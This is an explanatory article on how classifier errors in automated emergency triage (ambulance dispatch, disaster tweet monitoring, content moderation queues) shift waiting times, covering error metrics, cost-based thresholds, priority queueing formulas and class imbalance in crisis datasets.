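# Automated triage errors in emergencies: how classifiers change who gets help first

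## What automated triage does and how its errors are counted

Automated triage uses software to sort requests for help by urgency when there are too few people or vehicles to handle them all at once. Ambulance services use it on emergency calls, disaster responders on social media messages, and online platforms on posts that may signal harm. The software is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each case a category or a score, such as the probability that a call concerns a cardiac arrest. When a classifier makes a mistake, it changes who gets help first.

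*Exploring the concept and structure of obstetric triage*, a study of maternity care, traces triage to two French military surgeons who sorted wounded soldiers. Crowded American hospitals brought the method into civilian emergency departments in the 1950s and 1960s. The study also cites a strict definition by Iserson and colleagues, under which triage requires that resources be at least moderately scarce, that a health professional examine each patient, and that a triage officer rank the patients by a fixed set of criteria. Automated systems still work with scarce resources and fixed criteria, but they shorten or skip the examination because the program has only a caller's words, a nurse's notes or an online post to go on.

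Emergency calls arrive at random, so any cost-effective ambulance system will sometimes have more patients than free ambulances, as Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. One patient then goes first and the others wait. Their trial took place in two Swedish regions with about 499,000 inhabitants and 32 ambulances at peak hours. In the United States, 911 staff answer more than 240 million calls a year, according to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

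A classifier's errors have to be compared with those of the arrangement it replaces. At a traditional call centre, according to NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, every call passes through the same queue regardless of urgency, so a person with chest pain can wait behind a dozen callers asking about a power cut. Where people do the triage, they also make errors. In *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) found that staff in emergency settings ranked between 5% and 23% of patients too low, depending on the study.

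### From request to response

Almost every system follows the same steps. A classifier scores an incoming call, post or account, a threshold or ranking determines what a person sees, and the person acts. A threshold is the score above which the system flags a case, or the standard above which it passes the case to someone else. Flagged cases are those the classifier marks as urgent, and the rest are unflagged.

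In the Swedish dispatch centres, a nurse answers the call and works through a structured interview on a screen. A rule-based program turns the answers into a priority: 1A or 1B for an ambulance with lights and sirens, 2A or 2B for one without, or a referral to other care. The centres typically keep an ambulance in reserve for priority 1 calls, so the patients who wait are mostly priority 2. When an ambulance comes free and two or more of those patients need it, the dispatcher selects them and presses a button to run a statistical model. The model scores each patient from 2,367 variables, most of them words in the free-text notes or answers from the interview. It marks the patient with the highest risk, in red when its confidence is high and in orange when it is low. The dispatcher then confers with the nurses and sends the ambulance.

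Disaster teams that monitor social media get far more messages than they can read. Incident Streams, a research competition at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), ran seven editions between 2018 and 2021 because emergency services lacked the tools and staff to monitor these channels. Its annotators labelled more than 130,000 tweets from 122 emergencies, including wildfires, floods, shootings and the Covid-19 pandemic. They gave each tweet labels from a list of 25 information types, such as a search and rescue request, and a priority based on how critical it was for a response officer to see it. Competing systems had to reproduce the labels for events that were new to them. In the field, such a system would show the officer the high-priority messages, and the officer would probably never read most of the rest.

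On large platforms, software is nearly always the first to check a post. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, checks posts automatically against its rules and removes most violating content before anyone reports it. People review the harder cases, ordered by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Posts about suicide or terrorism go near the front, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. The reviewers' decisions become training data for the software, so a wrong decision can affect later cases.

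### Four roles, and the errors each allows

The effect of a wrong score on a person depends on whether the software alerts a member of staff, ranks a queue, diverts the case to another service, or removes it from view.

When a system raises an alert, the case stays with the person already handling it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* describes a model in Copenhagen that analyses every emergency call live and recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest each second. The system can warn the dispatcher once that probability passes a set threshold. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes a simpler version in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where certain keywords in a call alert a supervisor, who can then monitor it live. If no alert comes, the dispatcher still has the caller on the line and can recognise the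 emergency unaided. A false alert takes up the dispatcher's attention and may send an ambulance where nobody needs one. A missing alert does more harm if dispatchers come to take the lack of an alert as reassurance. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Ranking changes the order in which people see the cases, so when software places one patient too high, it pushes another down. The Swedish trial therefore counted a decision as correct when the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to be sickest, and ties also counted as correct. Dispatchers made the correct decision 65.3% of the time in pilot data, and a simulation suggested that the model would do so 70.3% of the time. The patient ranked second in a dispatch centre still gets an ambulance, but in a queue that never empties, a low rank can mean that nobody ever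 looks at the case.

Diverting ends a person's contact with the service or moves it elsewhere. In Arlington County, Virginia, an automated voice answers the non-emergency line, tells callers with an emergency to hang up and dial 911, and asks the others why they are calling. According to Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (PSAPs are the centres that answer 911 calls), software then compares the caller's words with lists of phrases for topics such as storm damage or towed cars. If it finds a match, it asks the caller to confirm the topic and offers a text message with a link. The caller can opt out at several points and wait for a call-taker; otherwise the call ends without one. An emergency is missed at this stage only if the software matches it to the wrong topic and the caller accepts the match. That could happen to a frightened or confused caller, or to one who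 reports a fallen tree and has not yet mentioned the person under it.

Location can also serve as the classifier. During a surge in calls after an event such as a building collapse, NTIA's fact sheet proposes sending all calls from the affected zone to a recorded message with safety instructions, while callers outside the zone reach a person. A caller inside the zone reporting a stroke unrelated to the collapse would hear the recording.

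When software removes a post automatically, staff don't see it. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described a system that might delete a post if it was nearly certain the post broke the rules, and ranked the post for human review if it was less certain. Software also closes some user reports with no person involved. If one of those posts or reports contains a plea for help, no staff member is there to notice the mistake, so it can stay out of the statistics unless someone looks for it.

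### How common the tools are

*Survey* (Carey, 2026), a 3 December article on the trade site EMS1, gives the newest figure, reporting that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The figure comes from the State of AI in Public Safety survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

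The 42% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of centres using automated triage, because it includes centres that are only considering a system and covers AI of every kind. An earlier survey gives some idea of the mix. Among centres that already had AI, a quarter used it for live transcription, 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. (That article also gives a figure of 42%, but for centres that did not yet use AI and were interested in it.) Using AI only for non-emergency calls still involves triage, because something has to establish that a call is not an emergency.

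Research on these tools is limited by comparison. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18. Eleven dealt with recognising or classifying patients and five with supporting dispatch decisions. Only two were randomised trials, and neither tested diversion. Eleven studies developed a model, but none tested it on independent data from elsewhere.

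### Counting the errors

Triage staff distinguish two mistakes. Under-triage means ranking an urgent case too low, and over-triage means ranking a non-urgent case too high. Invented numbers show how the usual measures follow from them. Suppose a centre takes 10,000 calls, of which 100 are truly urgent, and a classifier sorts them like this:

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
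| Flagged | 80 | 495 (over-triage) | 575 |
| Unflagged | 20 (under-triage) | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate, the share of all cases that are truly urgent, is 1%. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of urgent cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are urgent, here 80 of 575, or about 14%. About six of every seven flags are false because non-urgent cases far outnumber urgent ones, so even a 5% error rate among them produces 495 false flags.

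A base rate of 1% is realistic. Arlington's centre handled 78,552 emergency calls in 2022 and entered 839 cardiac arrests, roughly 1.1%. Set against all its calls, including 264,414 administrative ones, the arrests come to about 0.24%. (Several people may phone about one arrest, so the true share of calls is probably somewhat higher.)

Accuracy is a poor guide when some categories have far fewer examples than others, which is called class imbalance. The classifier in the table gets almost 95% of calls right, but a program that flagged nothing would get 99% right and miss every emergency. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, which counts rare categories as much as common ones. They compute F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) for each category and take the plain average. In the example, F1 is 0.24 for urgent calls and 0.97 for the others, so macro-F1 is 0.61. The program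 that flags nothing gets 0.50.

The error rate also depends on the denominator. The 20 missed calls are 20% of the urgent calls but 0.2% of all calls, and a centre could accurately publish either number. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of out-of-hours telephone triage in which the triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of high-urgency patients, and 46% when researchers looked at high-risk groups. Operators of diversion systems tend to count the calls diverted. Arlington, for example, recorded 74,601 automated interactions between May 2024 and February 2025. That figure measures work saved, and it would be the same whether or not some of those callers had needed an ambulance.

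All these measures depend on knowing which cases were truly urgent. The Swedish trial used the first vital signs that the ambulance crew recorded, combined into a standard score of how ill a patient is. This is fairly objective, but patients who waited longer also had more time to get worse or better before the reading. For the disaster tweets the standard was an annotator's judgement, and on platforms it is largely a reviewer's. Nguyen and colleagues list eight methods of identifying triage errors, from autopsies to malpractice claims, and note that studies using different methods found significantly different error rates. Comparing recall figures from different settings is therefore risky.

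Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. If the centre in the example lowered it, recall might rise to 95% while specificity fell to 85%. The classifier would then miss 5 urgent calls instead of 20, and flag 1,580 calls instead of 575. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted response. The American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage for trauma patients, which puts far more weight on missed cases. Hospitals can tolerate this much over-triage partly because a quick scan lets them downgrade a patient soon after arrival, whereas a dispatcher with one free ambulance has no similar chance to reassess.

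The last two quantities describe the staff. The override rate is the share of the machine's recommendations that staff do not follow. A low rate may mean that the advice is good or that nobody is checking it. Load is the share of the staff's working capacity used by incoming cases, so a team that can handle 12 calls an hour and receives 9 has a load of 75%. Lowering the threshold in the example gives the staff 1,005 more flagged calls, 15 of which are emergencies.

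## How a classification error becomes a delay

The harm from a wrong score depends on how many cases are waiting and how quickly people can work through them. Suppose that after a flood a response team receives 10,050 messages, 50 of them urgent. The classifier has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it flags 45 of the urgent messages and 500 of the 10,000 others. It flags 545 messages in total, so its precision is about 8%. The other 5 urgent messages are among the 9,505 unflagged messages.

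The team can read 218 messages in an hour. If it read at random from the whole pile, it would reach about 1 urgent message (50 × 218 ÷ 10,050). If it reads at random from only the flagged messages, it gets through 40% of them and reaches about 18 urgent ones. The classifier therefore lets the team reach about 17 times as many urgent messages in an hour, even though eleven out of twelve of its flags are wrong.

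After that hour, 32 urgent messages are still unread. The classifier missed 5 of them and correctly flagged the other 27, which are waiting because 500 false alarms are in the same queue. In the first hour, over-triage therefore delays about five times as many urgent messages as under-triage does.

The team finishes the flagged messages after 2.5 hours and reaches a caught message after 1.25 hours on average. If it then works through the unflagged pile in random order, it needs nearly 44 more hours and reaches a missed message about 24 hours after the start, on average. With no classifier, the average message would have waited about 23 hours. A missed sender therefore waits slightly longer than with no classifier, and almost a day longer than a sender whose message the classifier caught. If the team stops after the flagged messages, nobody reads the 5 missed messages.

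### Where to set the threshold

The standard way to choose a threshold is to compare expected costs. Let p be the probability that a message is urgent, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the effort is wasted only if the message is not urgent. Leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, and solving for p gives the rule:

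flag when p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general formula, which also allows for the consequences of correct decisions. Elkan also pointed out that standard learning methods implicitly use a threshold of 50%, which suits a service only if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful.

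The rule needs p to be a true probability, and a raw score often isn't one. Developers commonly train on samples with far more urgent cases than occur in real life, which inflates the scores. Elkan gives a correction for this. If half of the training messages were urgent, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 4% among the flood messages, where 1 in 201 is urgent. A team with a 5% threshold should leave that message unflagged.

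The cost rule is applied to each message separately and assumes that staff will read everything above the threshold, which the flood team can't do. Suppose that the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for urgent messages and one for the rest. The threshold that produces 545 flags then corresponds to a probability of about 0.8% that a message is urgent, which is the right place if a miss is about 118 times as bad as a false alarm. But the team can read only 218 messages this hour. If it reads a message with a probability of 1% while one with a probability of 10% stays unread, swapping the two raises the number of urgent messages it can expect to reach without adding work. Such swaps are possible until the team is reading the 218 messages with the highest scores, so the rule becomes "read the top k", where k is the number of cases the staff can handle.

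Under the bell-curve assumption, the top 218 messages contain about 40 urgent ones, compared with 18 when the team read flagged messages at random. The last message to make the list has about a 3% probability of being urgent, so the shortage of readers has raised the effective threshold from 0.8% to 3%. If every miss is equally bad, the relative harm of misses and false alarms no longer affects which messages the team reads, but it still matters for staffing. At the 118-to-1 ratio, the expected benefit of reading the next message is nearly four times the burden of reading it, which is an argument for more readers.

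A classifier that is best by the usual measures may not be best for this task. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds on an earlier result that selecting the k highest scores is optimal when each correct selection earns the same reward. It proves that seven common measures, including accuracy and calibration error (the gap between stated and actual probabilities), are not aligned with maximizing that reward. Whether a message makes the list depends on how its score compares with the others, which those measures were not designed to capture.

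When an alert only prompts someone to act, sending more alerts can leave higher-risk people without help. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, model a service in which a flag makes people more likely to request help and requesters get the available slots at random. In their example, each of 100 people requests help with probability 0.1, or 0.6 if flagged. With 40 slots, the service does best to flag the 60 people with the highest scores. With 10 slots, it should flag only the top 30, because extra flags would bring in lower-risk requesters who take slots from higher-risk ones.

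Chan and colleagues then ran a simulation based on data from a sepsis warning system in eight New York hospitals. Commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the best threshold's benefit. A model with an AUC of 0.806 also outperformed one with an AUC of 0.826 by up to 22.8%, even though AUC is a standard measure for choosing models. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random false one. These simulated gains depend on the assumption that slots go to requesters mostly at random.

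A false alarm also causes more delay when the queue is longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) studies staff who check AI-produced drafts, and finds that a check is worthwhile only when the probability of an error exceeds a threshold that accounts for the delay to other tasks. By the same reasoning, a false alarm in triage takes a few seconds of a reader's time in a quiet hour, but in a busy hour it also delays everyone further back in the queue. A threshold chosen on a quiet day will therefore be too low in a surge.

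### When messages keep arriving

The simplest case is a backlog that arrives all at once, but more often messages keep coming. The team reads the oldest flagged message first and turns to unflagged ones only when no flagged message is waiting. Queueing theorists call this a priority queue without interruption, because the reader finishes the message in hand even if a more urgent one arrives. *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* (Cobham, 1954) introduced the formulas for this kind of queue, using the example of urgent messages competing for a crowded communication channel.

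Let ρ be the total load, ρ1 the load from flagged cases, and W0 the average time until the reader finishes whatever is in hand when a new message arrives. A flagged message first waits W0. It then waits for the flagged messages already in line. Their average number is their arrival rate times their average wait W1, and reading them takes ρ1 × W1. So W1 = W0 + ρ1 × W1, which gives:

W1 = W0 / (1 − ρ1)

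An unflagged message also has to wait for the message in hand and the flagged messages in line, which together take W1. In addition it waits for the unflagged messages ahead of it and for every flagged message that arrives in the meantime. Over a wait of W2 these two groups take ρ × W2 between them. So W2 = W1 + ρ × W2, which gives:

W2 = W1 / (1 − ρ) = W0 / ((1 − ρ1)(1 − ρ))

An urgent message that the classifier misses waits like any other unflagged message, so it waits 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as one the classifier catches, where ρ is the load on staff. That is 2 times as long at 50% load, 5 times at 80% and 20 times at 95%. A more accurate classifier misses fewer messages, but this ratio depends only on how busy the staff are.

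We can quantify this by assuming that the flood messages arrive steadily in the same proportions and that the team works as one reader, whose reading times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 16.5 seconds per message.

| Load | Messages per hour | Average wait if flagged | Average wait with no classifier | Average wait if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 109 | 8 seconds | 17 seconds | 17 seconds |
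| 80% | 174 | 14 seconds | 66 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 95% | 207 | 17 seconds | 314 seconds | 331 seconds |

The waits are short because each message takes little time, and they grow in proportion to job length. For one ambulance with one-hour jobs, the values in the bottom row would be 1 hour, 19 hours and 20 hours.

A missed message waits 1/(1 − ρ1) times as long as it would with no classifier. At 95% load, that is only about 5% longer, because flagged messages make up only 5% of the reader's work. If a low threshold caused so many false alarms that flagged messages took up half of the reader's time, a missed message would wait twice as long. Over-triage therefore delays missed cases as well as caught ones.

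*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) expresses the average wait of truly urgent cases as recall × W1 + (1 − recall) × W2, where W1 is the average wait of the urgent cases the classifier flags and W2 that of the ones it misses. In the paper's example at 95% load, the average is 48 seconds, down from 314. The 10% of urgent messages that the classifier misses account for 33 of those 48 seconds, so a low average can hide long delays for a few people. If recall is lower for one group than for another, that group's average wait is longer.

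Thompson and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) modeled software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. They assumed one radiologist who needs 10 minutes per scan, a disease present in 10% of scans, and software with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 89%. They report that the software saves a patient with the disease about 2 minutes when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, and about an hour when the radiologist is busy 80% of the time. The hour looks too high, because the average wait without software is only 40 minutes with those settings, and their formulas imply a saving of about 36. Triage still helps most where staff are busy, which is also where a miss causes the longest delay.

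Urgent cases that no classifier looks for can wait longer because flagged cases move ahead of them. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a radiology queue with software that looks for a blocked artery in the brain but not for a subdural haemorrhage, a bleed on the brain's surface. At 80% load, the software saved the artery patients the most time when it wrongly flagged about 20% of the other scans it checked. The haemorrhage patients then waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without the software. With still more false alarms, the artery patients saved less time, and the extra wait for haemorrhage patients grew to about 50 minutes. A cardiac arrest alert could similarly delay stroke patients if an emergency service uses it to reorder a queue.

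### What the formulas assume

Kesten and Runnenburg rederived Cobham's result in *Priority in waiting line problems* and set out its conditions in full. Cases arrive at random and independently of one another. A single server takes cases within each class in order of arrival and never interrupts a job. The total load stays below 1, and the averages apply once the queue has settled into a steady pattern.

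Several of these conditions can be relaxed. With a team of servers who all work at the same average speed, the ratio 1/(1 − ρ) stays the same and only W0 shrinks. If a flagged case can interrupt a routine job instead of waiting for it to end, the gap between flagged and unflagged cases widens. An ambulance on its way to a minor injury can turn round for a cardiac arrest, but a call-taker can't easily drop one caller for another. In the radiology simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues, the difference between interrupting and not interrupting faded as the load approached 1.

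The condition that the load stays below 1 fails when triage matters most. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, when the total load passes capacity, the higher-priority classes still get service after a finite wait, but the lowest class waits without limit. Suppose 1,000 flood messages arrive every hour and the reader can handle 218. Flagged messages would take up only a quarter of the reader's time and wait about 22 seconds each. The unflagged pile would grow by nearly 800 an hour, and a plea for help that the classifier missed might not be read until the surge ended.

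Patients' conditions also change while they wait. *Waiting time analysis in a finite-capacity multi-server systems with dynamic priorities* (2026) models a hospital in which patients in the lower class move to the higher one after 8 hours on average. The twentieth patient in the lower class would probably move up before getting a bed, so reducing the higher class's priority also lengthened this patient's wait. Moving up would shorten the wait of a patient who was first ranked too low, but only if somebody checks again and notices the change. Triage based on social media posts can't detect such a change unless the author writes again.

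### Queues sorted by an unreliable classifier

Operations researchers studied misclassified customers early, but little work followed. Van der Zee and Theil (1961), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, calculated the expected waiting time for one server and two priority classes when some customers are in the wrong class. Half a century later, Li and Glazebrook (2011) could name only one other treatment of classification errors in queues with several classes, by Argon and Ziya. According to *Scheduling with Predictions* (2022), the early results hold only when the errors are known and very small.

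Van der Zee and Theil recommended a "mixed" group between the two classes for customers whose probability of belonging at the front is neither high nor low. In the flood example, suppose that at 95% load the clearly urgent messages take up 5% of the reader's time and a middle group takes up another 15%. A message in the middle group then waits about 21 seconds, instead of about 5.5 minutes in the unflagged pile. The messages left at the back wait about 6.5 minutes, a minute longer than before. Most of the 5 missed messages probably scored just below the threshold, so the middle group would catch several of them.

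*Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (Argon and Ziya, 2009) showed that adding priority classes lowers the total harm from waiting when that harm grows in proportion to time. Every customer in the model sends a signal equal to the probability of being the more important type. Serving the customer with the highest signal first does better than any policy with a fixed number of classes. This is the continuous version of "read the top k". Sorting into classes loses information, since a message with a probability of 60% and one with a probability of 4% look the same once both are flagged.

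The result reverses when each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the last. In the simulations with quadratic costs, where doubling the wait quadruples the harm, ranking by score performed poorly, and sorting cases into two classes worked well. Strict ranking ignores time already spent waiting, so newcomers can repeatedly overtake a low-scoring case. Within a class, the case that has waited longest goes first, which limits how long anyone waits. Neither cost curve fits every emergency. In a cardiac arrest, most of the harm comes in the first minutes, so the score matters more than the time in line, whereas an untreated infection gets more dangerous by the hour.

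A queue can also combine the score with the time already waited. When the classes are known, the usual rule serves the case with the highest product of service speed and harm from further delay. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) adapts this rule to a content moderation queue in which a classifier predicts the class. A naive version assumes that delaying any flagged post does as much harm as delaying a truly harmful one. The paper's version uses the classifier's known error rates to work out the mix of true classes in each predicted class, then averages the harm from delay over that mix.

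In the flood example, suppose that delay does 100 times as much harm to an urgent message as to a routine one, and that the harm from each further minute grows in proportion to the time already waited. Only 8% of flagged messages are urgent, so delaying a flagged message does, on average, about 9 times as much harm as delaying an unflagged one. Under the corrected rule, the reader turns to an unflagged message once it has waited about 9 times as long as the oldest flagged one. Under the naive rule, it must wait 100 times as long. Allowing for the classifier's mistakes therefore limits how long a missed urgent message can wait. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng proved that their rule is close to optimal for a single reviewer working near capacity. On simulated queues built from real online comments, it beat the best of 672 configurations of a machine-learning scheduler.

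These approaches keep the classifier and change what happens after it. Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem instead changed how the model is trained, as Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) reports. Most medical triage software first predicts a diagnosis and then looks up its priority. The three researchers trained a model to place each chest X-ray directly into one of four queues to minimize the cost of waiting. On 112,120 X-rays, this cut the total cost of waiting by more than 30% compared with diagnosing first. In theory, the two methods perform equally well only if the diagnoses are always right. The reduction comes from a simulated radiology department and depends on the urgency rankings that clinicians supplied for 13 lung conditions.

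Triage by a person also takes time. Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022), in *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, modelled a single server who must choose between helping the next customer and stopping to find out how urgent the waiting customers are. Triage was most useful when the load was neither very low nor very high. When few customers are waiting, there is little to reorder, and when many are waiting, triage takes up time the server needs to help them. Software that scores a message in a fraction of a second avoids most of this delay, so its benefit can keep rising with the load, as it does in the FDA models.

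Dispatchers have to decide which ambulance to send as well as which call to answer first, because the ambulances are in different places. In *A model for optimally dispatching ambulances to emergency calls with classification errors*, McLay and Mayorga (2013) modelled this choice when the priority of a call may be wrong, aiming to cover as many truly high-risk patients as possible. They compared policies that over-respond to the apparent risk with policies that under-respond, and the value of each choice depended on where the ambulance and the patient were. Sending the nearest ambulance to a false alarm leaves its neighbourhood relying on one further away, so someone who calls later may wait longer.

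## Why rare and urgent categories are missed most

The flood example assumed a classifier that catches 90% of urgent messages. Classifiers trained on real disaster posts often do much worse on the messages responders most need to see, partly because those messages are rare. *FUSED*, by Mittal, Yu and Ramakrishnan, describes a system for passing social media posts to the right first responders. They trained and tested it on 70,396 labelled tweets from Incident Streams, a research competition on disaster tweets. Of these tweets, 29,897 were irrelevant and 28,143 mentioned a location, but only 115 asked for goods or services and 61 asked for search and rescue.

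Other collections are similarly lopsided. HumAID, a set of about 77,000 hand-labelled disaster tweets, has only 358 (0.5%) about missing or found people, and its largest category is about 59 times as big, according to *A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (2026). Rare kinds of message also tend to be more urgent. Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, in *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End*, observed that the more common a kind of message was, the less critical people judged it to be.

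### How training neglects a rare category

A classifier learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss is usually the average of −ln(q) over all the training examples, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If a model ignores what each tweet says and gives every tweet the same 61 in 70,396 chance of being a rescue request, matching how rare they are, its average loss for that category is 0.007. If it does the same for irrelevant tweets, giving every tweet a 42% chance of being irrelevant, its average loss is 0.68. Learning to recognize rescue requests can therefore reduce the loss by only about a hundredth as much as learning to recognize irrelevant tweets.

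Models also learn from small batches of examples. Mittal and colleagues used 256 tweets at a time, so about four out of five batches would contain no rescue request. Each of those batches pushes the rescue score down.

The shortage of examples is itself a problem, because 61 tweets contain only a few of the ways people ask for rescue, and the next disaster will bring different place names, hazards and slang. Wrong labels also do more damage in a small category. One wrong label among 61 rescue requests affects 1.6% of the category, while one among 29,897 irrelevant tweets makes almost no difference.

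Mistakes are likely because the boundaries of these categories are vague. A tweet saying that someone's aunt isn't answering the phone might be a rescue request, a request for information or neither. In Incident Streams, one assessor usually labelled all the tweets from an event. The organisers didn't have the time or money for a second assessor to label the same tweets, so nobody knows how often two assessors would have agreed.

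Many programs also miss rare cases because they flag a case only when its probability passes 50%. Rescue requests are so rare that a tweet passes this threshold only if its wording is about 1,150 times as common in rescue requests as in other tweets. To be labelled irrelevant, a tweet needs wording only 1.4 times as common in irrelevant tweets as in others. Mittal and colleagues ran their classifier with the 50% threshold on about 189,000 tweets on Hurricane Ida, which hit the United States in 2021. It flagged no requests for search and rescue and none for goods or services.

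Overall accuracy can be high even when a classifier misses every urgent case. A program that never flagged a rescue request would be 99.9% accurate on the 70,396 labelled tweets and would miss all 61 requests. The same problem arises in detecting suicide risk on a large platform. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, using fraud detection as their example, note that algorithms designed to maximise accuracy tend to put every case in the majority class.

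### What Incident Streams measured

NIST, the US standards agency, launched Incident Streams in 2018 with fifteen test events and about 20,000 labelled tweets, according to NIST's *Overview*. By the final year, 2021, the collection had 136,263 labelled tweets from 98 crises. (It covers 122 crises in all, but some have no labels.)

Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, in *Incident Streams 2020*, set out the labelling scheme. The four priorities were low, medium, high and critical, and the top two meant that an emergency manager should look at the message promptly or immediately. Calls for rescue or evacuation were examples of critical information, as was news of a second gunman or an aftershock. The organisers called six of the 25 information types "actionable" because their average priority was the highest:

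- requests for search and rescue
- requests for goods or services
- calls for people to leave or move to an area
- reports of emerging threats
- reports of new incidents within the disaster, such as trapped people
- reports of available services

The organisers considered missing actionable information much worse than showing noise, so besides accuracy they reported an F1 score that measures only how well a system finds the tweets belonging to each type. In the first year, systems found news reports and expressions of sentiment fairly well but struggled with search and rescue requests. Newer neural models raised the scores in 2019, but results on the actionable types still lagged.

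Wang and Lillis (2021), in *UCD-CS at TREC 2021 Incident Streams Track*, published the scores for the final year, when their team from University College Dublin led on many measures:

| Measure, 2021 | Median system | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 25 types | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| F1, all 25 types | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| F1, six actionable types | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| F1, priority labels | 0.20 | 0.27 |

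The accuracy figures look good only because most labels don't apply to most tweets. On the 70,396 tweets that Mittal and colleagues used, a program that assigned no labels would average 89.6% accuracy across the 25 types. The median system in the 2021 test scored about the same, although on different tweets. Accuracy is also a poor guide to which system handles the actionable types best. The most accurate entry had an F1 of only 0.22 on those types, and the entry that did best on them had an accuracy of 0.87, below the median.

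Even these scores are probably too high. The organisers could not label every tweet, so assessors read mainly those that the competing systems had ranked highest for a type or for priority. A rescue request that every system scored low never reached an assessor, so it did not count as a miss. In 2021 the organisers had assessors read further down the rankings for part of the test, and F1 fell for all 13 events they could compare.

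The priority labels also shifted over time. Assessors marked about 1% of messages as critical in earlier years, but 13% and 9% of relevant tweets in the two 2021 editions. Buntain and colleagues suggest that the tweets may have been different, because the organisers had begun collecting them long after the events, or that assessors may have lowered their standard. A model trained on the older labels would be scored against a different meaning of "critical".

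### Results from 2026

CrisisBench combines eight earlier datasets into 87,455 English-language posts with 11 labels, and about 59% of the posts are labelled "not humanitarian". Jiang and Radenkovic (2026), in *Lightweight Machine Learning for Classifying Disaster-Related Social Media Posts*, tested simple classifiers on it. They chose a linear model that uses a post's words and word pairs and gives unusual ones more weight. On 17,356 posts that it had not seen, the model reached 83% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.66. On a smaller development set, a program that labelled every post "not humanitarian" got 59% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.07.

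In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied how to classify tweets from a new disaster when few labelled examples exist. For each of 10 disasters in HumAID, they gave small classifiers 5 to 50 labelled tweets per category and left the other training tweets unlabelled. In the method that worked best with very few labelled tweets, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, labelled the rest. Two small classifiers then trained on its labels and on each other's.

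With 5 labelled tweets per category, this method reached a macro-F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for a classifier trained only on the labelled tweets. Without GPT-4o's labels, the same method got 0.40. With 50 labelled tweets per category, the advantage disappeared, and a simpler method in which a classifier labels the extra tweets itself scored slightly higher, 0.66 against 0.65. Ativo and colleagues estimate that the GPT-4o method costs about $36 per disaster.

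The method needs unlabelled data that includes tweets from rare categories. The training data for Cyclone Idai, which struck southern Africa in 2019, contains only 13 tweets about missing or found people, short of the quota of 25. Scores for that category were close to zero.

GPT-4o, without training on the task, had different strengths from the trained CrisisBench classifier. The table gives F1 scores for categories that appear in both datasets.

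| Category | Trained classifier, CrisisBench (Jiang and Radenkovic) | GPT-4o without training, HumAID (Ativo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not humanitarian | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Requests or needs | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Injured or dead people | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Missing or found people | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Displaced people and evacuations | 0.44 | 0.77 |

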